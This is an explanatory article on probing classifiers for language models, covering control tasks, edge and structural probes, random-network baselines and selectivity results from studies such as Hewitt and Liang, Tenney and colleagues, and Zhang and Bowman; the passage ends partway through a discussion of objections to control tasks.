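# Probing tasks in language models: separating what pretraining taught from what supervised training adds

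## What a probe is and why its training is a confound

In natural language processing, a probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property of a text, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the internal states of a neural network. Training the probe does not change the network. If the probe does well on sentences outside its training data, researchers often conclude that the network learned the property on its own from raw text. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to studies from 2015. It spread quickly because little else could show what neural networks had learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing them.

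Researchers train a probe on thousands of labeled examples, so part of its success may come from that training rather than from the language model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a high score shows that the model encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Much of the later work on probing is an attempt to answer this question.

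### Layers, representations and two kinds of training

A language model assigns probabilities to words given their context. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of a model that, given "so long and thanks for", assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and less to other continuations. It computes these probabilities with a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them.

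Pretraining sets those numbers. The training program runs the network on a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the word that actually came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the right word more probable. Llama 3.1 405B was trained this way on more than 15 trillion words and parts of words. BERT, which many probing studies examined, was trained with a variant in which the program hides some words and the network predicts them from the words on both sides. Neither method uses labels for nouns, subjects or anything else a probe might later look for.

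The network works in layers. In a transformer, the design behind BERT and most current language models, each word enters as a vector, a fixed list of numbers that depends on which word it is. Every layer then computes an update and adds it on. Barez and colleagues write the step roughly as

new vector = old vector + attention + multilayer perceptron

where the attention part brings in information from other positions in the text and the multilayer perceptron transforms each position separately. The vector at a word's position after a given layer is the word's representation at that layer. It equals the starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added, which will matter below. For a sense of scale, *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) examined a model with 28 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, and fitted a separate probe at every layer.

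Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on data for a particular task, such as reviews that people have marked as positive or negative, and this changes the model's weights. In probing, researchers freeze the model's weights, run text through it to collect the representations, and train only the probe.

### What probes try to read

Part-of-speech tagging labels each word in a text with a tag for its grammatical class. "Book" is a verb in "book that flight" and a noun in "hand me that book". A word type is the word as a dictionary entry, and a word token is one occurrence of it in a text, so those two phrases contain two tokens of the type "book". In two large English collections that Jurafsky and Martin tabulate, 85 to 86% of types take only one tag, but the ambiguous types are so common that they account for 55 to 67% of tokens.

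A dependency relation is a labelled link between two words, one of which depends grammatically on the other. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) uses the examples "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". "Love" is a noun in both, but it is the subject in the first and the direct object in the second. A fixed vector for "love" would be identical in the two sentences, so no probe could identify the relation from that vector alone. The representation also has to carry information about the neighbouring words.

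Whether a word's vector can reflect the words after it depends on the model. A left-to-right model computes each vector from the word itself and the words before it. "Love" comes first in "love is blind", so its vector in such a model cannot reflect "is blind" at any layer. BERT also uses the words that come after, so its vector for "love" can reflect "is blind".

Two expressions corefer when they refer to the same thing. In "Janet said she would back the bill", "she" may well refer to Janet, and a coreference probe has to predict whether it does. Coreference and dependencies are both relations between two expressions, so probes for them take two expressions' vectors as input, while a tagging probe takes one.

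### One sentence through a probe

Take "love is blind" again, and a frozen model with vectors of 1,024 numbers. Running the sentence up to the chosen layer gives three vectors, one per word. Call the one for "love" h. A linear probe computes

softmax(Wh + b)

W is a table of weights with a row for each possible tag and a column for each number in h, and b holds one more number per tag. With the 45 tags that Hewitt and Liang took from the Penn Treebank, a large body of English text that linguists annotated by hand, W and b contain 46,125 numbers to fit. Multiplying W by h and adding b produces 45 scores. Softmax turns these into probabilities by raising e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If there were only three tags, with scores of 2 for noun, 1 for verb and 0 for adjective, the probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the probe would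 predict "noun".

At first W and b are arbitrary, and so are the probe's answers. The annotators marked "love" as a noun, so the training program shifts W and b slightly to make "noun" more probable for this h. It does the same for the other words in each sentence, but never changes the vectors. Hewitt and Liang trained on 39,832 annotated sentences and then counted how many tags the probe got right in other sentences.

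A multilayer probe adds an intermediate step, computing softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), where g replaces negative numbers with zero. With 1,000 intermediate values, Hewitt and Liang's default, a probe on the same vectors has just over a million numbers to fit. The added step lets the probe detect properties that depend on a combination of values, such as one that is present when two numbers in h are both high or both low but not when they differ. A linear probe misses such properties because it can only add up weighted evidence.

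A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a representation lacks some information, because it tests only whether the information can be decoded linearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes this distinction and cites work in which a non-linear probe recovered syntactic structure better than comparable linear ones in several languages. But a multilayer probe's success is harder to attribute to the model. Barez and colleagues note that the model may represent the property in a complicated form, or the probe may be computing it from other signals. Linear probes remain common. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), for example, used them to identify the subject, verb and object of a sentence from a single vector, with high accuracy.

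### Entropy and cross-entropy

Accuracy counts right answers and ignores how close the call was. Much of the later work on probing counts bits instead.

Suppose that half the words in some text are nouns, a quarter verbs and a quarter adjectives, and that someone has to transmit the tags one at a time as zeros and ones. A good code is 0 for noun, 10 for verb and 11 for adjective. The average cost is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits per tag, and no code can beat that average. This minimum is the entropy of the tags. In general, if p(t) is the share of tag t, the entropy is

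H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Now suppose the sender wrongly guesses that a quarter of the words are nouns, a quarter verbs and half adjectives, and designs the code around that guess. Nouns and verbs then take two bits each and adjectives one, so the average rises by a quarter of a bit, to ½ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 1.75 bits. This average is the cross-entropy, −Σ p(t) log₂ q(t), where q is the guess. It equals the entropy when the guess is right and otherwise exceeds it.

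A probe makes a new guess for every word, based on that word's representation. The code length of a label, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave it. The 0.67 for "noun" above gives about 0.6 bits, while a probability of 0.01 for the correct tag would give 6.6 bits. The average code length over many words is the probe's cross-entropy, which training reduces. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Shannon's source coding theorem to derive the link between prediction and code length, by which a model that predicts labels well can also encode them in few bits. If a probe reduced the code length in the example from 1.5 bits to 0.2, the representation, as read by that probe, would have saved 1.3 bits per tag.

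Two probes can have the same accuracy but need different numbers of bits to encode the labels. If one probe always gives the correct tag a probability of 0.51 and another always gives it 0.99, both have perfect accuracy, but encoding each label takes 0.97 bits with the first probe and about 0.01 with the second.

### Where a high score can come from

Suppose a probe tags 97% of new words correctly. Researchers hope that such accuracy comes from structure the model learned in pretraining, and it may. This is plausible because nouns and verbs have different neighbours, so distinguishing them helps a network predict words. Its vectors for nouns may therefore end up in a different region from its vectors for verbs.

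A probe can also get its accuracy from word identity. The starting vector depends only on the word type, and the layers add to it rather than overwrite it, so later vectors will often still reveal the word. Jurafsky and Martin report that giving each word its most frequent part-of-speech tag is about 92% accurate on English newspaper text, while the best systems and human annotators reach about 97%. A probe could therefore come within about five points of that ceiling using only word identity, which any encoding that keeps words distinct would provide. That accuracy would not be evidence that pretraining taught the model any grammar.

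The last source is the mapping that the probe learns from its labels. Some of this learning is unavoidable, because the tag names are the annotators' convention and the probe has to connect them to the vectors. But a capable probe can learn much more than this from its labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post that accompanied Hewitt and Liang's paper, describes a toy language with three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a model whose representations distinguish Q from the other two but not R from S. A probe that sees only this two-way distinction cannot separate R from S, and its errors correctly show that the model doesn't distinguish them. Real vectors usually also contain the word's identity, so the probe can memorise from its labels which words are R and which are S. Its results then no longer show that the model lacks the distinction.

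Hewitt and Liang state that if a representation keeps all the information in a sentence, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough labelled data can learn any task from it. The blog post compares this to training a network to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, where nobody would say that the camera had learned to recognise objects.

Testing on new sentences, the usual guard against memorisation, doesn't remove the problem, because new sentences consist mostly of words that also appeared in training. A probe that has memorised "hesitantly is an adverb" will label "hesitantly" correctly in any new sentence where it is an adverb. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) therefore treats memorisation and surface cues as explanations that researchers must rule out before crediting a model with linguistic competence.

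In practice, a probing experiment returns a single score that combines these sources. Belinkov writes probing performance as a function of the model, the probe and the data used to train each, so a change in any of them can change the score. Potts argues in the lecture slides *Analysis methods in NLP* that probing is hard to tell apart from ordinary supervised learning with an unusual choice of input, and that a more powerful probe may "find" more just because it stores more in its own parameters.

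Researchers want to know whether the model developed a notion of some property, unaided, during pretraining. A good probe score can only support a narrower claim, which the blog post spells out. The representation has features that predict the property on new examples, and they do so better than a baseline, meaning a simpler representation such as a vector that ignores context. A stated family of functions can extract these features after a stated kind of training on a stated dataset. The gap between the two claims is the confound. Hewitt and Liang's remedy was the control task, which gives every word type a random label to measure how much a probe can memorise.

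Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy, because the two are equivalent in information theory. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) reply that the distinction is valid, also on information-theoretic grounds.

### The same problem under fine-tuning

Fine-tuning the model itself raises a related doubt. Suppose a pretrained model fails at a task, then succeeds after training on some labelled examples. The examples may have supplied the ability or only brought out one the model already had, a contrast Donoway and colleagues describe as teaching versus eliciting. Scores before training can't distinguish the two, since a model can fail in the same way whether the ability is hidden or missing. The difference matters in practice because bringing out a hidden ability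 may take very little data and computing power, so people with few resources could do it.

Probing a frozen model and fine-tuning it need separate treatment because the information learned from the labels ends up in different places. With a frozen model, all of it is in the probe's parameters, W and b, which researchers can inspect, shrink or discard without changing the original model. With fine-tuning, it is stored in the same weights that hold the results of pretraining. Fine-tuning also changes the question from what someone can read from a vector to what the model can do.

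## The standard probing tasks and what they reported

### From translation systems to sentence vectors

Some older machine translation systems relied on an explicit grammatical analysis of each sentence. The neural systems that replaced them did not, and in 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight asked what syntax these systems had learned anyway. They trained logistic regression, in effect a linear probe, on the vectors of two translation networks, according to *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (Starace, Papakostas and colleagues, 2023). Belinkov groups Shi, Padhi and Knight's study with several others. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik looked for meaning in vectors representing whole sentences, Alain and Bengio proposed the same method for image-recognition networks, and in 2017 Belinkov and others probed translation networks for morphology, the grammatical information in a word's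 form.

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) probed sentence vectors for three properties simple enough to leave little room for dispute: the sentence's length, whether a given word occurred in it, and which of two given words came first. They made some of the vectors by averaging the vectors of the words, and others with a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word. They trained this network to compress a sentence into one vector and then reconstruct it.

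Using the recurrent network's vectors, probes reached 82 to 87% accuracy on length and up to 91% on word order. With the averages, they reached 70% on word order, where guessing gives 50%, even though averaging discards order. Adi and colleagues suggest that some words tend to come before others. The probe also received the vectors of the two words being compared, so it could have learned these tendencies from its training examples. The word-occurrence task had a similar problem. When the researchers picked absent words at random from the whole collection, probes tended to memorise which words usually went with the answer "present". The researchers fixed this by choosing absent words only from those that served as present words for other sentences.

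Two years later, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, assembled ten sentence-level tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences. Two test surface properties, namely the sentence's length and which of 1,000 words it contains. Three test syntax, namely whether two neighbouring words have been swapped ("What you are doing out there?"), how deep the sentence's grammatical tree is, and which phrases make up the tree's top level. The other five, which they class as semantic, test the tense of the main verb, whether the subject is singular or plural, whether the object is singular or plural, whether an odd word has replaced a noun or verb, and whether two clauses have been swapped.

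The tense task used different target verb forms in training and testing, so a probe could not succeed by memorising them. Even so, a classifier given only which words occurred in a sentence reached 77.7%, not far below the 85% that Conneau and colleagues estimated as a reasonable ceiling. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the tense of the main verb was also the most common tense in the sentence, so a classifier could infer it from the other verbs.

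### Edge probing

A sentence vector mixes information from every word, so it is hard to tell where a property comes from. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) instead examined the vectors of individual words to see what each reflects about the word's role in its sentence. They called the method edge probing because it treats each annotation as a labelled edge in a graph, attached to one or two spans of text, each a single word or a phrase. The annotation supplies the spans, and the probe predicts only the label.

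The probe first shrinks each word's vector to 256 numbers with a linear map, using one map for the first span and another for the second. It then pools each span into a single vector:

r = Σ aᵢeᵢ

Here eᵢ is the shrunken vector of word i in the span, and aᵢ is a weight that the probe computes from that vector. A softmax makes the weights in each span add up to one. The probe joins the two pooled vectors end to end and passes them through a small multilayer network, which outputs a separate probability for each possible label. The probe receives only the vectors of words inside the spans, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must have reached those vectors through the frozen model.

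One coreference item, whose correct label is "true", is the sentence "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", with "Disney" and "it" as the spans. BERT-large, the 24-layer version of BERT, produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of the two words, and the probe shrinks each vector to 256 numbers. Each span has only one word, so that word's weight is 1 and pooling changes nothing. For a span such as "the company", for example, the probe might give "the" a weight of 0.2 and "company" 0.8. The network then receives the two vectors as 512 numbers and computes one probability for "true" and one for "false".

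A probe on context-free vectors would have to give the same answer for "Disney sued the studio because it had copied a film", where "it" refers to the studio. Tenney and colleagues used such a probe as their main baseline.

They tested four models, including BERT and ELMo, an earlier model made of recurrent networks that read in both directions. They scored the probes by F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the probe's labels that are correct and R is the share of the correct labels that the probe finds. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

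| Task | What the probe labels | ELMo, context-free | ELMo, full | BERT-large, context-free | BERT-large, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | a word's grammatical class | 90.4 | 96.7 | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | the type of a phrase, such as verb phrase | 69.1 | 84.6 | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | the grammatical link between two words | 80.4 | 93.9 | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Entities | the kind of thing named, such as a person or organisation | 92.0 | 95.6 | 91.8 | 96.5 |
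| Semantic roles | who does what to whom | 74.1 | 90.1 | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Proto-roles (first dataset) | finer properties of a role, such as awareness | 80.1 | 84.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Proto-roles (second dataset) | the same | 82.1 | 83.1 | 81.6 | 84.1 |
| Relations | a real-world relation, such as cause and effect | 55.7 | 77.8 | 56.2 | 82.4 |
| Coreference | whether two expressions refer to the same thing | 75.3 | 84.0 | 75.7 | 91.4 |
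| Winograd coreference | the same, for pronouns that grammar leaves ambiguous | 54.3 | 53.5 | 53.0 | 61.4 |

Tenney and colleagues concluded that context helps mainly with syntax. ELMo's scores fit this well. Context adds about 14 to 16 points on constituents, dependencies and semantic roles, but 9 on coreference and at most 5 on proto-roles. It adds only 6 points on parts of speech, but the baseline was already at 90, and context removes two thirds of the remaining errors. The contrast is weaker for BERT-large, which they added in a later version of the paper. With BERT-large, context adds 15.7 points on ordinary coreference and 15.2 on dependencies.

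The Winograd items are much harder. In "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", identifying "they" as the characters requires some knowledge of why people entertain. Context did not improve ELMo's score on these items, and BERT-large scored 61.4, with a margin of error of about six points.

Context adds 22 points for ELMo on relation classification, which makes this semantic task look like an exception. However, a word such as "caused" often indicates the relation. When the researchers also gave the context-free probe the set of words in the sentence, it recovered more than 70% of that gain.

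Much of the useful context was also close by. A baseline that combined the context-free vectors of each word and the two words on either side of it closed 79% of the average gap between context-free vectors and the full ELMo, and it matched ELMo on constituents. ELMo's advantage was clearer over longer distances. Its dependency score was only 7 points lower for words with eight others between them than for adjacent words, while the baseline's score fell quickly with distance. A copy of ELMo with random weights above its word layer also beat the context-free vectors, though trained weights accounted for over 70% of the full ELMo's gain over those vectors.

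### Assigning tasks to BERT's layers

Traditional language software worked as a pipeline. One program tagged parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones found entities, semantic roles and coreference. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) reported that the information needed for these tasks appears in roughly the same order from BERT's lower layers to its higher ones.

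Their evidence came from training a series of edge probes for each task. The first probe could use only the starting vectors, the next could also use layer 1, and so on up to layer 24. If Δₗ is the number of points that the score rises when the probe gains access to layer l, the expected layer of the task is

Σ l·Δₗ / Σ Δₗ

Suppose a model has three layers, and probes that can use the first zero, one, two and three layers score 80, 86, 89 and 90. The rises are 6, 3 and 1, so the expected layer is (1×6 + 2×3 + 3×1)/10 = 1.5. The second measure was based on how much weight the probe that could use all the layers had learned to give each one.

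By both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. This order holds on average, and the tasks overlap a great deal. For many tasks, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The researchers attribute the early improvement to examples that a probe can guess from shallow cues. Relations and proto-roles had no clear location.

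Individual sentences could also depart from the order. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", probes on the lower layers of BERT-base, the 12-layer version, labelled "Toronto" as a place. At higher layers, the semantic-role probe identified "Toronto" as the thing he "smoked". The entity label changed to organisation only after that, which is correct because "Toronto" here refers to a team.

An average also depends on which examples go into it. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the scores on BERT-base and then sorted the examples by how many words each one spans. Longer examples generally had higher expected layers in coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations. When they compared examples of similar length, dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities in every range. But dependencies would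 have a higher expected layer than entities if every dependency spanned at least nine words and every entity spanned three to five. By varying the mix of lengths, they could produce only 196 of the 5,040 possible orderings of seven tasks, so the kind of task still matters, but the published order partly reflects the lengths of the examples in each dataset.

### Distances in the syntax tree

In edge probing, the probe takes two words and predicts how they are related. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested whether a model's word vectors contain the whole syntax tree, including which words are linked.

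In a dependency tree, a line joins two words when one depends directly on the other, and the distance between any two words is the number of lines on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four lines from it in the tree, while "chef" is only one line from "was" because the chef was out of food. A full list of these distances is enough to rebuild the tree without its directions, since a line joins any two words at distance 1.

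The probe consists of one table of numbers, B, which it applies to every word in every sentence. It predicts the distance between words i and j as

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

This is the squared straight-line distance between the two vectors after B has transformed them. Training adjusts B to bring these predictions close to the true tree distances. Squaring suits trees because, if each line in the tree is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, the squared distance between two words equals the number of lines between them, by Pythagoras's theorem. For example, a path of four lines has a straight-line length of 2, and its square is 4.

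Hewitt and Manning scored the probe by joining the words of each test sentence into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance, then counting how many of the true links it contained. The best layer of BERT-large recovered 82.5% of them, BERT-base 79.8% and ELMo 77.0%. Linking each word to the next gave 48.9%. ELMo's context-free vectors gave 26.8%, and the strongest baseline, which passed those vectors through an untrained recurrent layer, gave 59.8%. That last baseline is the most informative because its vectors also mix in the surrounding words. ELMo still beat it by 17 points.

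A second version of the probe uses the squared length of a word's transformed vector to predict the word's depth, which is the number of lines between it and the top of the tree. This probe correctly identified the top word in up to 90.1% of sentences with BERT-large, compared with 64.4% with the untrained layer.

Hewitt and Manning also limited how many numbers per word B could output. Accuracy stopped improving beyond 64 or 128, although the original vectors have 768 or 1,024, so the probe needs only a small part of the vector space for syntax. They acknowledge that a deep network probe would almost certainly parse more accurately, but it would not test their claim that tree distance corresponds to distance between vectors.

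### What probes find in newer models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT (2018) to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, in six languages. They trained linear and multilayer probes at every layer to predict a word's lexeme (its dictionary form) and its inflection (such as plural or past tense). For example, "walked" shares its lexeme with "walk" and its inflection with "jumped".

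Linear probes identified English inflections with 90 to 100% accuracy in nearly every layer. Accuracy on lexemes started at 80 to 100% and fell in later layers, most steeply in Turkish, where it dropped from about 95% to 25%. Li and Subramani also report selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on Hewitt and Liang's control task with random labels. Selectivity was 40 to 60 points for inflection but close to zero for lexemes. The lexeme result is unsurprising because identifying the word form is usually enough to predict the lexeme, and it is all that the control task requires.

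The study also probed copies of two of the models, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, saved during pretraining. Accuracy on inflection was high in the earliest copies and rose slightly afterwards. Selectivity for inflection rose quickly over the first few copies and then levelled off. Lexeme accuracy mostly declined as pretraining went on.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for grammaticality, a property of whole sentences, using a probe that learns very little from its labels. They represented each sentence by the model's last-layer vector for its final punctuation mark, and subtracted the average vector for that mark so that the mark's identity could not affect the result. They then subtracted the average vector of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones to get a single direction, θ. The probe labels a new sentence with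 vector x as grammatical if the dot product θ·x is above zero.

They fitted the probe on examples from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on 67 sets of sentence pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". A probe succeeded on a set if it was significantly more accurate than probes fitted with shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points. The 25 models had between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. The success rate ranged from 13.4% of the sets for the smallest model to 94.0% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. Even in the five models with the strongest signals, successful probes averaged only 66.6% accuracy on English, where guessing gives 50%.

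The signal appeared at the word that made a sentence ungrammatical ("likes" in the example) but not at the word before it. A probe fitted on one kind of error often succeeded on others, though it was more accurate on the kind it was fitted on.

Grammatical sentences also tend to be more probable and plausible than ungrammatical ones, so Li and Kim checked whether the probe was detecting probability or plausibility instead of grammaticality. They fitted some probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, which should sharply reduce the accuracy of a probe that relies on probability. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. It was about one point lower on implausible sentences than on plausible ones. Grammaticality did overlap slightly with other properties, since probes fitted on it succeeded on 11.2% of tests for properties such as plausibility and truth,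 compared with 55.9% of tests on other grammatical contrasts.

Probes fitted only on English also worked to some extent on French, German, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese. In the Llama models, they succeeded almost as often as probes fitted on each language, but in OLMo 7B and Qwen3 4B they succeeded far less often.

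## Random networks and control tasks

Networks with random weights did surprisingly well as baselines in studies by Hewitt and Manning and by Tenney and colleagues. These networks had learned nothing about how words combine, so the probes' accuracy must have come from something else.

### Probes on untrained networks

Zhang and Bowman (2018) had already studied this in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They trained recurrent networks of equal size on four tasks: predicting words from their context, translating English into German, predicting a neighbouring sentence, and reproducing the input sentence. They left another network untrained, with weights drawn at random between −0.1 and 0.1. They then trained the same kind of probe on each network. Each probe had a hidden layer of 1,000 values between its input and output.

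The probes predicted either part-of-speech tags or supertags, a set of 1,327 finer labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours, such as whether a verb takes an object. Zhang and Bowman had about 50,000 annotated sentences and repeated the experiment with 10% and 1% of the training sentences. The baseline in the table gives every word its most common label in the training data. The best of the trained networks was always a language model that read in both directions.

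| Task | Labelled sentences used | Most frequent label | Untrained network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | all | 89.9% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertags | all | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

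With all the training labels, pretraining added only about 3 points on part-of-speech tagging and 8 on supertagging, and the untrained network beat networks trained to reproduce their input. With 1% of the labels, the gap between pretrained and untrained networks grew to more than 20 points on both tasks, and the untrained network fell below the baseline.

An untrained network can do this because it still computes a fixed function of its input. Each of the 50,000 word types in its vocabulary has its own vector of 500 random numbers, which stays the same every time the word occurs. These vectors almost certainly all differ, since, as Pimentel and colleagues point out, the probability of drawing the same vector twice from a continuous distribution is zero. The recurrent layers then mix in the vectors of the surrounding words, using the same random weights each time. This mixing need not erase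 the differences between words, so a probe with enough examples can learn to recognise the words. Engineers had long used this property in reservoir computing, where they keep a random network fixed and train only a classifier on its output, for tasks such as speech recognition.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that their probes recognised particular combinations of neighbouring words and recalled the tags that went with them in training. To test this, they trained probes to name a nearby word from a single vector, choosing among about 1,000 words. The probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. The trained networks therefore kept less information about nearby words but still supported better tagging, so their advantage can't come from making neighbours easier to recognise. This is good evidence that the trained networks had learned some syntax.

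The untrained network also complicates comparisons between layers. Its first layer scored 93.8% on part of speech and its second about 90.5%, and most of the trained networks also scored higher in the first layer. The architecture alone can produce this difference, so a higher score in a trained network's first layer does not by itself show that pretraining placed grammatical classes there.

A random network shows how much of a score a probe can achieve without pretraining. Hewitt and Liang set out to measure how much a probe memorises when it is trained on the pretrained network's representations, which a random network doesn't show.

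### A random label for every word type

Hewitt and Liang kept the trained representation and replaced the labels. To build a control task for part-of-speech tagging, they drew one of the 45 tags at random for each word type, in proportion to how common the real tags are. If they drew "adverb" for "love", then every "love" in the training and test sentences is labeled an adverb, whatever its role.

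The labels in a control task are assigned to word types at random, so nothing the model learned in pretraining helps predict them. A probe can still learn them by recognising each word from its vector and recalling its label, since each word type always has the same label. Its accuracy can be at most the share of test words that also occur in the training sentences, plus some lucky guesses on the rest.

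Dependency edges need a different construction. In the real task, the probe takes a word and predicts the position of the word that it depends on. A fixed position would not work as a random label because sentences differ in length. Hewitt and Liang instead randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: pick the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. If "blind" is assigned the last-word rule, the correct answer is "love" in "greed can blind love" and "blind" itself in "love is blind".

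For edges, the counterpart of a linear probe is a bilinear one. It gives each candidate word j the score

hⱼᵀAhᵢ

where hᵢ is the vector of the word in question and A is a table of learned weights, one for each pair of numbers from the two vectors. A softmax over the sentence turns the scores into probabilities.

The next table gives results on ELMo's first layer, with accuracies in percent. "Default" probes have hidden layers of 1,000 values and no constraints. Hewitt and Liang chose the setting for the "constrained" probes based on both accuracy and selectivity.

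| Probe | Tags, real | Tags, control | Selectivity | Edges, real | Edges, control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers, default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Linear or bilinear, dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
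| One hidden layer, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| Two hidden layers, dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| Linear or bilinear, constrained | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| One hidden layer, constrained | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Two hidden layers, constrained | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

The default linear probe and the default probe with one hidden layer differ by a tenth of a point on real tags but by more than 21 points on random tags. The probe with the hidden layer can memorise labels for most of the vocabulary, so its slight advantage on the real task may have nothing to do with ELMo. Using a linear probe doesn't rule out memorising either, since it still got 71.2% of the random tags right.

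Dropout was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time. It sets a random share of the values to zero at each training step (40% in the table) so that the probe can't depend heavily on any one of them. With one hidden layer, selectivity on tags fell from 4.5 to 4.1 with dropout. Researchers normally use dropout to stop a classifier from doing well in training but badly on new data. Dropout doesn't help here because memorised labels remain correct in new sentences.

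Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 values to 10 worked much better. Accuracy on real tags fell by only a tenth of a point, while accuracy on random tags fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. Ten values are apparently enough to distinguish grammatical classes but not thousands of word types. Penalising large weights also helped at the right strength, as did training on fewer sentences, at least for tags. The benefit of fewer sentences fits Zhang and Bowman's finding that memorising needs more labels than tagging does.

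The results for edges are less clear. The default probe with one hidden layer was more accurate on the random rules than on real syntax, so its selectivity is negative. The paper's text gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but its table lists 16.7 for the bilinear probe with dropout and 6.6 for the default. Selectivities for edges and tags are also hard to compare, because remembering one of three rules is easier than remembering one of 45 tags. The constrained probe with two hidden layers was still more accurate on real edges than the constrained bilinear probe, 92.8% against 91.0%. Hewitt and Liang take this to suggest that a bilinear probe can't extract some of ELMo's information about syntax, and accept that a multilayer probe may sometimes be better.

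Hewitt and Liang also compared the errors that default linear and multilayer probes made on part-of-speech tags. The multilayer probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns, but they often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun when the annotators had marked it singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe found separate signals for names and plural endings and combined them itself.

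### ELMo's two layers

Several studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same with a linear probe, which scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. But selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real tags and on random ones, was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0) because the probe learned fewer of the random tags there. The first layer is closer to the word vectors, so its small lead in accuracy may come from making words easier to identify.

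A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.1% accuracy on an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's context-free vectors, and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer. Accuracy alone therefore shows no gain from training, but selectivity was 8.8 on the second layer and only 1.6 on the untrained one. The probe had less word identity to work with on the second layer, so it must have used something else.

The reversal doesn't extend to edges, where the bilinear probe had nearly the same selectivity on both layers (6.7 and 6.2) and was 5 points more accurate on the first. The accompanying blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, presents the difference in selectivity for tags as a reason to reopen the question of which layer better represents parts of speech, but doesn't settle it.

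### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks remove ambiguity. A part-of-speech tagger has to decide in each sentence whether "love" is a noun or a verb, while in a control task "love" always has the same label. The best solution to a control task is therefore a lookup table, which has no weights to fit. It returns the label a word had in training and guesses the most common label for new words. If 3% of test words are new and the most common label fits 13% of those, the table is right about 97.4% of the time.

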